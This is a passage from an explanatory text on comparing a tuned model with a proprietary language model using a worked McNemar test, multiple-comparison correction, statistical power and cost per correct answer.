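Suppose that the test has 300 questions and these results:

| | Proprietary model right | Proprietary model wrong | Total |
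|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model right | 225 | 30 | 255 |
| Tuned model wrong | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

The tuned model scores 85% and the proprietary one 80%. The exact McNemar test uses only the 45 questions that one model alone answered correctly. If the models were equally good, each of the 45 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 is

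$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{45}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{45} \approx 2 \times 0.018 \approx 0.04.$$

The sum gives the chance that the proprietary model wins 15 or fewer of the 45. Doubling it allows for the chance that the tuned model could have fallen behind instead. The result is below 0.05, so the tuned model's lead is only just significant at the usual level. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the true advantage could be tiny.

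One mistaken reference answer could change the verdict. If correcting it turned a single win for the tuned model into a win for the proprietary model, the split would be 29 to 16 and *p* would rise to 0.07. The buyer should therefore examine the disagreements before calculating anything, and without knowing which model gave which answer.

A company that compares several challengers with the default also needs a stricter significance threshold, because each comparison is another chance for a challenger to win by luck. With five challengers, dividing 0.05 by five gives a threshold of 0.01, which the lead in the example would not meet. A simpler method is to choose the best challenger on one set of questions and test it against the default on a fresh set.

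If the tuned model really had a five-point advantage of this kind, the difference would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time on a 300-question test, and more than four times out of five on a 600-question test. A buyer who sees no significant difference on 300 questions has therefore not shown that the models are equal.

To get the cost per correct answer, divide the total cost of a run by the number of correct answers. If the tuned model costs 4 cents a question and the proprietary one 6 cents, the example gives

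$$\frac{300 \times 0.04}{255} \approx \$0.047 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{300 \times 0.06}{240} = \$0.075.$$

The tuned model's large apparent savings depend on someone else hosting it at that price. If it needs a dedicated server costing $3,000 a month, then at 20,000 questions a month it costs 15 cents a question and nearly 18 cents per correct answer. It becomes cheaper than the proprietary model only above about 47,000 questions a month.

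Cost per correct answer can also favour a poor model. One that costs a cent a question and gets 60% right has a cost of 1.7 cents per correct answer, the lowest of all, but it gives 40 wrong answers in every hundred. The buyer can correct for this by adding the cost of errors, *w* for each wrong answer:

$$\frac{c + (1 - a)\,w}{a}$$

When *w* is $1, the cheap model costs 68 cents per correct answer, the proprietary model 33 cents and the hosted tuned model 22 cents.
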